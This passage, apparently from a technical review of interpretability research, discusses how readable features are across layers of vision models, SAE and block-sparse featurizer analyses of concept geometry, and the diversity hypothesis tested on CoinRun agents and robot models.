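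Models with more concentrated heatmaps had clearer features. Across the six models, this concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. People can more easily tell what matters to a feature when it responds to one small area than when it responds to half the scene. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't significantly predict any of the scores. With only six models, other differences in their training could explain these patterns, and nobody has shown that concentration also accounts for differences between layers.

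Researchers can compare many more units with automated measures. In *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants in the two-choice task with a program that compares images by visual similarity. Its scores correlated closely with people's scores. Colin and colleagues report that the differences it found between models came mainly from a minority of very unclear units. But since the program performs the same task, it may also be able to choose correctly by elimination.

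*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses automated scores, after checking them against human judgements. It reports large differences between common models, with lower scores for most vision transformers and for smaller, less accurate CNNs. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no practically relevant differences in their 2023 experiment. These studies measure different things, so it is still unclear which models or layers are easiest to interpret.

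### Does an "object" feature detect an object or a texture?

A deep feature can have a clear label that is wrong in an important way, such as "dog" for a GoogLeNet channel that detects fur. If many late "object" features are mislabeled like this, deep layers may be less abstract than they appear from their labels.

The categories in the layer-by-layer studies don't settle the question. In the annotations of 6,600 features, sky and ground count as objects, although a network could recognise either from colour and texture alone. The ViT's late feature for freight cars depends partly on graffiti, so even a feature for a specific manufactured object can rely on surface patterns.

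Some late features clearly represent surfaces. In the last block of a vision transformer, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found one feature for bathroom tiles and another for the brown fur of Saint Bernards. The fur feature is useful for classification because it is specific to a breed, but it needn't represent a dog's shape.

The task also affects how much late layers depend on textures. Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three vision transformers and a ResNet-50 to classify microscope images of blood cells. In the transformers, the share of neurons with labels for colours and textures rose, while the shares for objects, plants and animals fell. For blood cells, a deep layer that represents colour and texture is probably doing what the task requires.

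There is also good evidence that some deep features respond to more than texture. The clearest example is from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), in which Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied a ResNet version of CLIP. One neuron in the model's deep layers responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it to a neuron that neuroscientists had found in the human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A photograph, a drawing and a written word share hardly any texture, so texture can't explain the CLIP neuron's responses.

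CLIP neurons that respond to both a character and the character's written name are easy to label, but they may not be typical of deep layers. Training on captions encourages CLIP to represent the two together, while training only on ImageNet labels does not. Still, classifiers trained without captions can also learn more than texture. GoogLeNet's dog-head units, for example, respond to a head and neck only when they are in the right arrangement.

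Dorszewski and colleagues cite two earlier studies of entire networks in which vision transformers relied less on texture than CNNs did. Researchers often test this with images that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The network's classification shows whether the outline or the surface influenced it more, but not which features represented each.

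Recording a single feature's response to such images would answer the question more directly. If a "cat" feature responds to the cat with elephant skin and to a plain silhouette of a cat, it detects shape. If it responds to a patch of cat fur alone, "fur" is the better label. A feature might respond to all three, and an accurate description would then need more than one word.

CLIP's abstract neurons also need longer descriptions. Goh and colleagues found that attaching a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple made CLIP classify the apple as an iPod. Someone who had seen only photographs of the objects that activate these neurons would have no reason to expect this.

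## Is a deep concept a single direction?

Most of the methods described so far, including linear probes and SAEs, treat a concept as a direction in a layer's activations. If deep concepts have a different shape, these methods could make a layer look harder to read than it is.

The assumption they share is the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it for an activation vector a with d numbers, which is a weighted sum of directions from a list of length c:

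a = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c

The hypothesis has three conditions:

- There are many more directions than dimensions (c is much larger than d).
- Any two directions are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to 0.
- Only a few of the weights z differ from zero for any one input.

The first condition requires superposition, and the other two keep the interference small. If the directions for car, dog and boat are 120 degrees apart in a plane, they break the second condition, because their dot products are −½. But a space with several hundred dimensions has room for thousands of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If all three conditions hold, finding a layer's concepts means finding the list of directions, which is what an SAE is meant to do.

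### One concept, several directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week, which fits the way the week repeats. The weak version is almost impossible to disprove. Lee and colleagues also point out that the main mathematical arguments for linear concepts in language models apply only to the last layer, so they give no reason to expect linear concepts in the middle of a network.

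The result also depends on how the analyst defines the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether a concept keeps the same direction in different kinds of images. They matched images of two objects with similar images of three, subtracted one activation vector from the other, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. They did this within one kind of image, such as spheres, and between kinds, such as spheres and raised fingers. The table gives the share of cases, across 46 vision models, in which the directions agreed more than expected by chance.

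| Change | Within one kind of image | Between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |

Many models have one direction for "one more sphere" and another for "one more finger". In a supervised ViT, counting directions from different kinds of images had a cosine similarity of at most 0.05. In SigLIP, which is trained with captions, the similarity was about 0.5 between spheres and dots, but 0.17 to 0.39 for most other pairs. Models whose directions were more consistent within each kind of image also tended to share them between kinds.

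Even within one kind of image, the supervised ViT's cosine similarities were only 0.45 to 0.59. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the shared direction explains only part of the change from two to three. Sonthalia and colleagues examined only the models' final representations, so they could not tell whether the directions were more or less similar in earlier layers.

A successful probe doesn't settle whether a deep concept is a single direction either. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a concept can be easy to read with a weighted sum even if the concept accounts for very little of the variation in a layer.

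### 32,000 directions in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained an SAE on DINOv2 to see how far the hypothesis holds in a large vision model. DINOv2 represents each token with 768 numbers. The SAE had 32,000 directions and reconstructed more than 88% of the variance using only 8 of them per token. They required each direction to be an average of real activations, which makes the set of directions more stable from one training run to the next.

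They then trained linear readouts for three tasks and measured how much each direction contributed. For segmentation (labelling every part of an image), the 50 most important directions all responded along the contours of objects. For depth estimation, they altered images to remove particular cues, for example by blurring away shadows. The important directions fell into three main groups, which responded to converging perspective lines, to shadows, and to changes in the level of detail. The last group resembles GoogLeNet's high-low frequency detectors.

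This agrees with the neighbour counts that suggested DINOv2 keeps simple visual properties into its late layers. But some of the boundary directions are specific to animals' ears or the edges of towers, so they are probably new features built from edges and other information rather than the original edge detectors.

For classes such as "rabbit", one of the three directions most important for classification was often active almost everywhere except on the rabbit. This activity disappeared when the researchers masked the rabbit, so the direction isn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues call these "elsewhere" concepts and describe them as meaning roughly "the object is in this image, but not here". People can state such a concept, but they would probably misread its heatmap as showing that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

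Other findings fit the linear hypothesis less well:

- Three directions were active across the whole dataset. They encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom, so this information isn't sparse.
- The directions began at random and moved closer together during training, instead of spreading out towards right angles.
- Some directions were almost exact opposites and had opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts. An SAE whose weights can't be negative needs two directions for what may be one axis.

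The SAE may have caused some of the clustering, since it places more directions where the activations vary most, so the researchers also looked at the tokens without it. Within a single image, the tokens lay close to a smooth surface with few dimensions, on which neighbouring parts of an object were close together. Patch position accounted for part of this structure. A probe could recover a patch's exact location up to layer 8, but its accuracy then collapsed, and by the end of the network only a two-dimensional map of rough location remained. The tokens still formed a smooth surface after the researchers removed the position information.

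### Mixtures of typical examples

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It divides a layer's concepts into groups, such as animals, colours and textures. Each group has a few archetypes, which are typical or extreme examples. A token picks a mixture from each relevant group and adds the mixtures together:

x = Σ_g Σ_j w_gj a_gj

Here a_gj is archetype j in group g. Within each group, the weights w_gj are never negative and add up to 1. A patch of brown rabbit fur might be 0.8 rabbit and 0.2 fox, plus 0.9 brown and 0.1 grey, plus 0.7 fluffy and 0.3 smooth. The name comes from the Minkowski sum, the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each of several shapes.

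Under the linear hypothesis, a token's activation can always move further in the "rabbit" direction. If the activation is instead a mixture of archetypes, the weight of "rabbit" can't exceed 1, so the concept is strongest at its archetype. Moving further creates activations that the network never produces itself, which might explain why strong interventions along a direction often stop working.

The main theoretical argument is based on how attention works. An attention block runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the image's tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1. The block adds these outputs, which gives a sum of mixtures. However, the vectors come from the current image, so they aren't a fixed set of archetypes like "rabbit" and "fox". The argument also doesn't cover the MLP.

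The researchers describe their experimental evidence as preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, but this would be true of many curved shapes. Paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to that region, which is nearly guaranteed because each step goes from one real token to the next. Mixtures of ten archetypes reconstructed an image's tokens better than the SAE did, but those archetypes had to fit only one image, whereas the SAE's directions have to work for all of them. This test also used a single group of archetypes, so it didn't check whether tokens are sums of several mixtures.

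Even if the hypothesis is correct, analysts can't identify the groups from one layer's activations, because different sets of shapes can have the same sum. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. Fel and colleagues conclude that analysts would need attention weights and earlier layers to find the right groups.

### What an SAE does to a curved concept

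A concept manifold is a simpler alternative to single directions. It is a curved or multidimensional region that holds all the variants of one concept. Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ of a curve as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A direction at angle φ can reconstruct this point with a squared error of sin²(θ − φ), so it works well only for orientations close to φ. With eight evenly spaced directions, and one active at a time, the error can be as high as 0.15. It takes 32 directions to bring the largest error below 0.01. Two directions at right angles would represent every orientation exactly if both could be active together, with positive or negative weights.

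*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent such a region. In capture, a small set of features covers the whole region, and the same features are active for every variant. In shattering, each feature covers a separate piece. In dilution, many features overlap, and no small set of them covers the whole region. In artificial data made from circles, spheres and other known shapes, the outcome depended on how many features the SAE could use at once.

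The team then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and on average found dilution. For the concept of a year, some features responded to years in a particular decade, while others responded to years with a particular last digit. The features together preserved the order of the years, but the order could not be read from any single feature. This could explain why training an SAE twice on the same layer often produces different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve.

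Analysts can try to regroup the features that belong to the same manifold. Comparing the features' directions failed, because features of the same manifold often don't point in similar directions. Grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better. This recovered known manifolds for temperature and colour and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because it is less reliable when features belong to several manifolds. They also tested it only on a language model.

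### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the unit of the SAE instead. Their block-sparse featurizers look for small groups of directions, called blocks. The underlying model is that an activation vector is the sum of a few points, each from a different concept's region, plus some noise:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + noise

Each region must fit into a space with a small number of dimensions, b. A block of b directions can then describe any point in the region as m_g = z_g D_g, where D_g holds the directions and z_g holds their weights.

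The featurizer works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns x into a list of weights and divides them into blocks.
2. It computes each block's norm, ‖z_g‖ = √(z_g1² + … + z_gb²).
3. It keeps all the weights in the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.
4. A decoder adds up the directions of the remaining blocks, multiplied by their weights.

Suppose three blocks have the weights (3, 4), (4.5, 0) and (−1, 2). Their norms are 5, 4.5 and about 2.2, so with k = 1 the featurizer keeps the first block, including both its weights. An SAE limited to two weights would keep 4.5 and 4, losing the 3 and with it part of the first concept.

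The norm stays the same if you rotate the axes within a block, so the choice of blocks doesn't depend on which axes training produced. The weights can be negative, because with only non-negative weights, a block with two directions at right angles could cover only a quarter of their plane. After training, the norm shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variant it is.

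The researchers first tested three versions of the method on artificial data with 128 known concepts, four of them active at a time. Half of the concepts were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres. The researchers measured how much of each concept's variance one block could reconstruct. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible with knowledge of the true spaces. An SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best features as the concept had dimensions.

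This test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, since the data followed the same model as the featurizer. The test also left out any additional features over which the SAE had spread a concept, so the SAE's low score doesn't mean it lost the other half of the information.

### Two to four dimensions in DINOv3

Real networks have no known answer to check against, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe the final-layer activations of DINOv3. Some of those bits record which features are active. Choosing 2 of 10 blocks takes about 5.5 bits, while choosing 6 of 30 separate directions takes about 19. Larger blocks need fewer of these bits but more weights. In the version of the method that keeps directions within a block at right angles, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. In another version the best size was between one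 and three, so single directions did as well as larger blocks in some settings. The differences near the best size were small, and the researchers trust the general advantage of blocks more than any exact size.

They also gave the blocks up to 16 directions and measured how many each block used. The measure is 1 if a block varies along only one direction and 16 if it varies equally along all 16. The average levelled off between 2 and 4.

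In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional. An average across blocks doesn't prove this, since a minority of complex blocks could raise it. A block could also combine separate concepts that often occur together. For example, one block responds to arches, and its activations move steadily from the bottom of an arch to the top. Another covers hands holding an object, from wrist to fingertips. The featurizer can't distinguish one concept with variations from several parts that usually appear side by side, because both would make efficient blocks.

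In one comparison, maps of where blocks respond were about five times smoother across the image than those of SAE features. Smooth maps may be easier to look at, but a block takes more work to describe than a direction, because an analyst has to name both the concept and the ways it varies.

The researchers checked the variation in two blocks against a known physical cause. They rendered twelve 3D objects while moving an artificial sun around and above them, then searched for blocks that responded to the light in the same way on every object. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another how much shadow it cast. The norm of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true brightness at every height of the sun.

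These are clear examples of concepts that are readable in the last layer and don't depend on what the object is. They are weaker evidence for multidimensional concepts, because brightness is a single quantity and the norm is a single number. The researchers chose these two blocks because the blocks followed the light on the twelve objects, so a test on new objects would be more convincing.

Interventions also provide some evidence. In the image generator SDXL, the researchers found a block for pretzels and set it to different positions during generation, which produced pretzels with different twists and knots. The position within a block can therefore affect the output, although this was a different kind of model and nobody could give the block's axes simple names.

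### One region behind the curve detectors

Fel and colleagues also re-examined GoogLeNet's curve detectors. The ten original units and the additional detectors Gorton found each cover only a narrow range of angles, but Fel and colleagues found a single block with 16 directions that was active for curves at every orientation.

To find out how the block represents orientation, the researchers showed the network drawn curves, rotated them through 360 degrees, and recorded the block's contribution m(θ). Since a full turn brings the curve back to where it started, m(θ) traces a closed loop, which they split into waves, or Fourier components:

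m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_n (p_n cos nθ + q_n sin nθ)

Here m₀, p_n and q_n are fixed vectors.

| Component | Repeats every | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 360° | 59% |
| n = 2 | 180° | 18% |
| n = 3 | 120° | 12% |

The first component distinguishes all orientations. The second has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated 180 degrees. The researchers connect this to units in the original catalogue whose responses repeat every 180 degrees.

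Any closed loop can be described by Fourier components, so the researchers checked whether the smaller components could be noise. They gave the same block an artificial signal containing only the first component plus random noise of matching strength. The second and third components then each accounted for about 0.04% of the variation, hundreds of times less than with real curves.

Together, the components can produce narrow detectors. Let δ be the angle between a curve and the orientation that a unit prefers. A unit that reads only the first component responds as cos δ, which is positive up to 90 degrees away. If it reads all three equally, it computes:

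cos δ + cos 2δ + cos 3δ

This sum is 3 at the preferred orientation, falls to 0 at 45 degrees, and is close to 0 or negative everywhere else. Ten such units with different preferred orientations would look like ten separate curve detectors, although they all read from the same region.

The continuous region could also be a result of the detectors. If ten units each respond to a narrow range of angles, their combined activity automatically traces a loop with several Fourier components. Because the layer's activations are the values of its units, the experiment can't show that the continuous region came first and the detectors read from it. It does show that one block describes the whole family more simply than a list of detectors. Whether the network treats orientation as continuous depends on how later layers use it.

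### How different are the early layers?

If the curve detectors are pieces of a continuous region, the early layers, like the deep ones, don't consist of simple, separate directions. The loop's first three components take up as many as six dimensions, though most of its variation is in the first two. That makes it about as complex as an average concept in the last layer of DINOv3. The ViT's curve detectors could be pieces of a similar region.

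Early layers would still be easier to read, because people already know how a curve can vary, so they can name each piece ("curve facing up") and recognise that the pieces belong together. For a dog's face, the pieces are harder to name and to recognise as one family. Some deep features that seem obscure or redundant may be such pieces.

Concepts may become more complex with depth, but this has not yet been shown. The curve result comes from an early layer of a convolutional network, while the estimate of two to four dimensions comes from the last layer of a vision transformer. To test this, researchers would need to train the same featurizer on every layer of one network.

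Single directions may also be good enough for many purposes. Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short distance, so an SAE feature can accurately describe a small part of a manifold. This fits Sonthalia and colleagues' finding that directions nearly always agree to some extent within one kind of image. An SAE that reconstructs a layer well must also preserve the shape of the layer's manifolds, even if it spreads them across many features. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from Goodfire, where many of the people behind block-sparse featurizers work, describes SAEs as still useful for those who keep these limits in mind.

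How much the approximation matters depends on the task. *Structuring Sparsity* rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well linear readouts worked. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the activations retained only about 80% of their variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. An SAE makes different errors from rounding, so these thresholds are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a list of directions can be enough to explain why a network chose "rabbit" and still miss details needed to estimate a continuous quantity such as distance.

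## Which layers of a game-playing network can be read?

The layers of a game-playing network don't always get harder to read with depth. In 2020, researchers analysed a network trained to play the video game CoinRun and found features for coins, enemies and obstacles in the third of its five convolutional layers. The layers before and after it were much harder to interpret. The researchers suggested that a layer becomes readable when the training environment is varied enough. Later work supports this idea only in part.

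### The game and the network

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level seen from the side, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava, to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level at random from the same set of objects, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. The network sees one 64 × 64 colour image at a time and has no memory. Since a single image doesn't show movement, the game draws two small grey squares in the top left corner whose shades show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

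The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin. The value output therefore estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for each remaining time step (γ = 0.999). If success is certain but 100 steps away, the correct value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of the bonus.

The filter sizes determine how much of the image each convolutional layer can take into account:

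| Layer | Channels | Filter size | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 × 5 | 16 × 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 5 × 5 | 24 × 24 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 × 5 | 42 × 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 × 5 | Most or all of the image |

The receptive fields grow quickly because the network halves the grid after the first, third and fourth layers. It halves the grid again after the fifth. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, then compute the value and the probabilities of nine actions.

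The researchers modified a larger design, IMPALA, to make the network easier to interpret. They removed the residual connections, so all information has to pass through every layer. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to help most. This concentrated the object features in the third layer, rather than spreading them over several layers and mixing them with less interpretable features. The sharp peak in readability is therefore partly a result of the design, and a deeper network with residual connections might have no single layer that is so easy to read.

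### Finding the features that affect the value

To find the features that matter, the researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output into contributions from the units of an earlier layer. A simple method multiplies each unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to it. But suppose the output rises by 1 as a coin feature goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. If the feature's activation is 2, the sensitivity is zero, so the method attributes none of the output to the coin feature, even though the feature raised it by 1.

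Integrated gradients, the method they chose, avoids this by averaging the sensitivity while scaling all the activations up from zero:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the layer's activations, F is the part of the network that computes the value from them, and ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit. In the example, the average sensitivity is ½, so the coin's contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full increase. The contributions of all units always add up to F(a) − F(0).

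The researchers then applied NMF to the attributions from a few thousand observations, rather than to the activations. NMF can't handle negative numbers, so they separated the positive and negative contributions and stacked them. They labelled the few resulting directions by looking at the parts of the observations that activated each one most. With four directions, the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". NMF on the activations also produced less important features, such as the edges of boxes and the ends of platforms.

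These labels helped explain some of the network's mistakes. In one level, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

The sign of an attribution is harder to interpret. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network that needs to raise its value estimate by 2% there could add 1% for each. It could also add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. In that case, a negative attribution for the wall would not mean that the wall makes success less likely.

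The label "coin" is also incomplete because the same direction responds to the speed square in the top left corner when the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers can use position to separate the two. This is another way for unrelated concepts to share a channel and remain distinguishable.

The feature may also depend on a coin's surroundings. When other researchers put coins in random places and repeated the analysis, several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none clearly detected coins in every context. But they used a slightly different version of the game and recalculated the directions for the new levels, so they didn't test whether the original coin direction still worked.

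### Why the third layer?

The first two layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour configurations, which the network used to detect the game's few visual patterns. The last two layers seemed to contain mixtures of object combinations that the researchers found hard to interpret.

Receptive field size may be one reason. A third-layer unit receives input from about a seventh of the image, probably enough to cover an object and its immediate surroundings. Two layers later, a unit can respond to almost any arrangement of objects on the screen.

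The CoinRun network's first layers may have been hard to read because the game reuses the same graphics, so a particular arrangement of coloured pixels may be enough to recognise a buzzsaw. Training on photographs instead favours general edge detectors. Receptive fields don't explain the difficulty, since GoogLeNet's first layers are among the easiest to read.

### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

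To check the labels, the researchers removed individual features from the network. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the following matrix removes the part of an activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged:

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

They built P into the next layer's weights so that the layer could no longer read the buzzsaw direction. Each direction was close to a single channel, so this was nearly the same as deleting the weights from that channel. They then tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

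| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies increased collisions with right-moving enemies as well as left-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn around after the agent has failed to notice them. Both results are much stronger evidence for the labels than the example images are, because the researchers predicted which ability each edit would damage.

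However, the edited agent still avoided many buzzsaws. Making them invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it by only 12.4, or 39% as much. Removing more directions in the same way raised that share to about 50% at most before it affected the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore detect buzzsaws in other ways too.

Another third-layer direction, which the researchers labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", may carry the remaining information about buzzsaws. Every example image for it contains a buzzsaw, but during play it often responds to platforms without one. The information could also be spread over many channels that don't look like buzzsaw detectors. In both cases, the readable feature explains part of how the agent avoids buzzsaws, but far from all of it.

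### The diversity hypothesis

The objects in the third layer are also the ones that CoinRun randomly rearranges in each game level. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data vary enough at that level.

The claim that interpretable features arise only when training is varied assumes that people can interpret a feature only if it is general. Without variety, a network can succeed by memorising, so it has no reason to learn general features. The converse, that varied training produces interpretable features, is weaker, because variety in something irrelevant to the task wouldn't produce features for it. The researchers expected it to hold often in practice, but not always.

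The hypothesis explains all three groups of layers in the CoinRun network. The arrangement of objects varies a lot, and the object layer is readable. The graphics and the rules of the game hardly vary, and the layers that might represent them are hard to read. But the researchers devised the hypothesis after seeing this pattern, so the pattern can't count as a test of it.

As a test, they trained networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They based their ratings on how consistently a feature responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table averages the results across the two networks and, for the ratings, across the two researchers.

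| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so they differed in how well they handled new ones. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent played, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

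Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the agents got better at new levels, but the ratings stayed low. The ratings improved mostly between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels.

The ratings were also very noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value graph was, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers called the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

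Another problem is that the rating criteria combine whether people can tell what a feature detects with whether the network uses it sensibly. A feature that detects a particular background object could be easy to name and still get a low rating, because the background shouldn't affect the value. Part of the trend may therefore show only that networks trained on few levels rely on irrelevant details.

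*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) provides separate evidence that agents memorise when their levels don't vary. Agents played a collection of games, each with its levels in a fixed order. They learned to complete the first several levels in most games, but when the levels came in random order, they showed almost no general skill. This supports the link between variety and general skills but doesn't show whether the features became harder to read.

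### Why feature visualisation fails

Feature visualisation, which produced recognisable curves and dog heads for GoogLeNet, worked only in the first layer of the CoinRun network. In later layers, including the one with the coin and buzzsaw features, it produced indistinct clouds of colour.

The researchers tried shifting the image more or less between steps, penalising extreme colours, and visualising NMF directions instead of channels. They also retrained the network with randomly generated graphics and with noise added to the images. None of this noticeably improved the results.

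One suspected reason feature visualisation fails here is that the game requires too little vision. If a few pixels are enough to identify a coin, the network never has to learn what a whole coin looks like. Such a shortcut works on images from the game, but many other pixel patterns can also activate the feature, and feature visualisation finds those. Adding visual variety with random graphics didn't help when the network could still solve the task with shortcuts, which complicates the diversity hypothesis.

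*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) provides further evidence that simple games need little learned vision. Agents could reach expert scores in Pong without learning any visual concepts in their convolutional layers, whose weights were random and never changed. These agents used only a few of the 64 neurons in the next layer, and removing those neurons reduced the agents to random play. Harder games needed more neurons, with 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders.

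Earlier work on Atari games had more mixed results. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared agents trained with seven algorithms. For an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest, one synthesised image seemed to show submarines and the seabed, but images for an agent trained with a different algorithm were unreadable. The paper also describes a neuron that detects submarines, found by watching activations during play, in the last of one agent's three convolutional layers. First-layer filters sometimes resembled edge detectors but were less crisp than those in image classifiers, perhaps because the games are visually simpler than photographs.

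A possible remedy is to search only among images that could occur in the game. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) did this with a second network that had learned to generate game states. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with memory, extends the idea to sequences of images by training a network to simulate the game. Most individual neurons in the agent's memory remained hard to interpret, though combinations of neurons looked more meaningful. The draft also reports, without giving figures, that the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often when its buzzsaw direction was replaced with its direction for boxes, which are safe to land on.

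### Other game-playing networks

No later study seems to have repeated the CoinRun experiment in another game by varying the number of levels and rating the features. Trim and Grayston's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examined a network with 15 convolutional layers that solves randomly generated mazes, but didn't vary the training. The network's first layer responded almost only to walls, paths and corners. Some channels in the next block responded near the agent, and deeper layers were increasingly hard to interpret.

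This fits the diversity hypothesis, since the walls and paths differ from maze to maze and are simple enough for a first-layer filter to detect. But it also fits the more familiar pattern in which layers become harder to read with depth. Trim and Grayston mostly inspected activation maps by eye, so they may have missed features in deeper layers that other methods would reveal.

SAEs have been less useful for game-playing networks than for image models. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) trained SAEs on networks that play Ms. Pac-Man. Some features were interpretable, but fewer than experience with language models would suggest, and many features never became active. The SAEs for the best-playing networks consistently had about 400 to 550 active features, close to the layer's 512 neurons. This could mean that the networks store few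 features in superposition, but DuPlessie notes that the SAEs may have failed to find more.

Two other cases suggest that single channels may be enough for some games. The CoinRun directions were close to single channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in a network that solves this puzzle game, every interpretable SAE feature had a channel that represented it about as well or better. If this holds more widely, superposition is probably not the main reason the other layers of these networks are hard to read.

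### Memorised features in robot models

The closest later test of the diversity hypothesis used robot models rather than game-playing ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They compared a version of the model π0.5 trained on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, with one trained on DROID, a much more varied collection of real-robot recordings.

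An SAE feature counted as general if it responded to the same kind of event in many recordings, such as the moment before the robot grasps an object, and as memorised if it was tied to a particular recording or scene. Across four layers, about 11% of the features in the DROID version were general, compared with 3% in the LIBERO version. The version with more varied training had a larger share of general features, as the hypothesis predicts.

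Memorised features were often readable too. Swann and colleagues randomly sampled 20 features from each of two middle layers and judged 34 of 40 interpretable in the LIBERO version and 31 of 40 in the DROID version. The samples are too small to show that less variety makes features easier to read, but they count against the idea that people can interpret only general features.

These results may differ from the CoinRun results partly because the studies defined "interpretable" differently. Swann and colleagues accepted any feature whose activity matched an identifiable event or visual state, so a feature for one particular kitchen could qualify. The CoinRun raters also asked whether the feature's influence made sense, and a feature for a memorised background would fail that test. The robot models were also trained to imitate recordings rather than to maximise reward. Before they saw any robot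 data, they had learned from vast numbers of images and texts, and some of their readable features may come from this earlier training.

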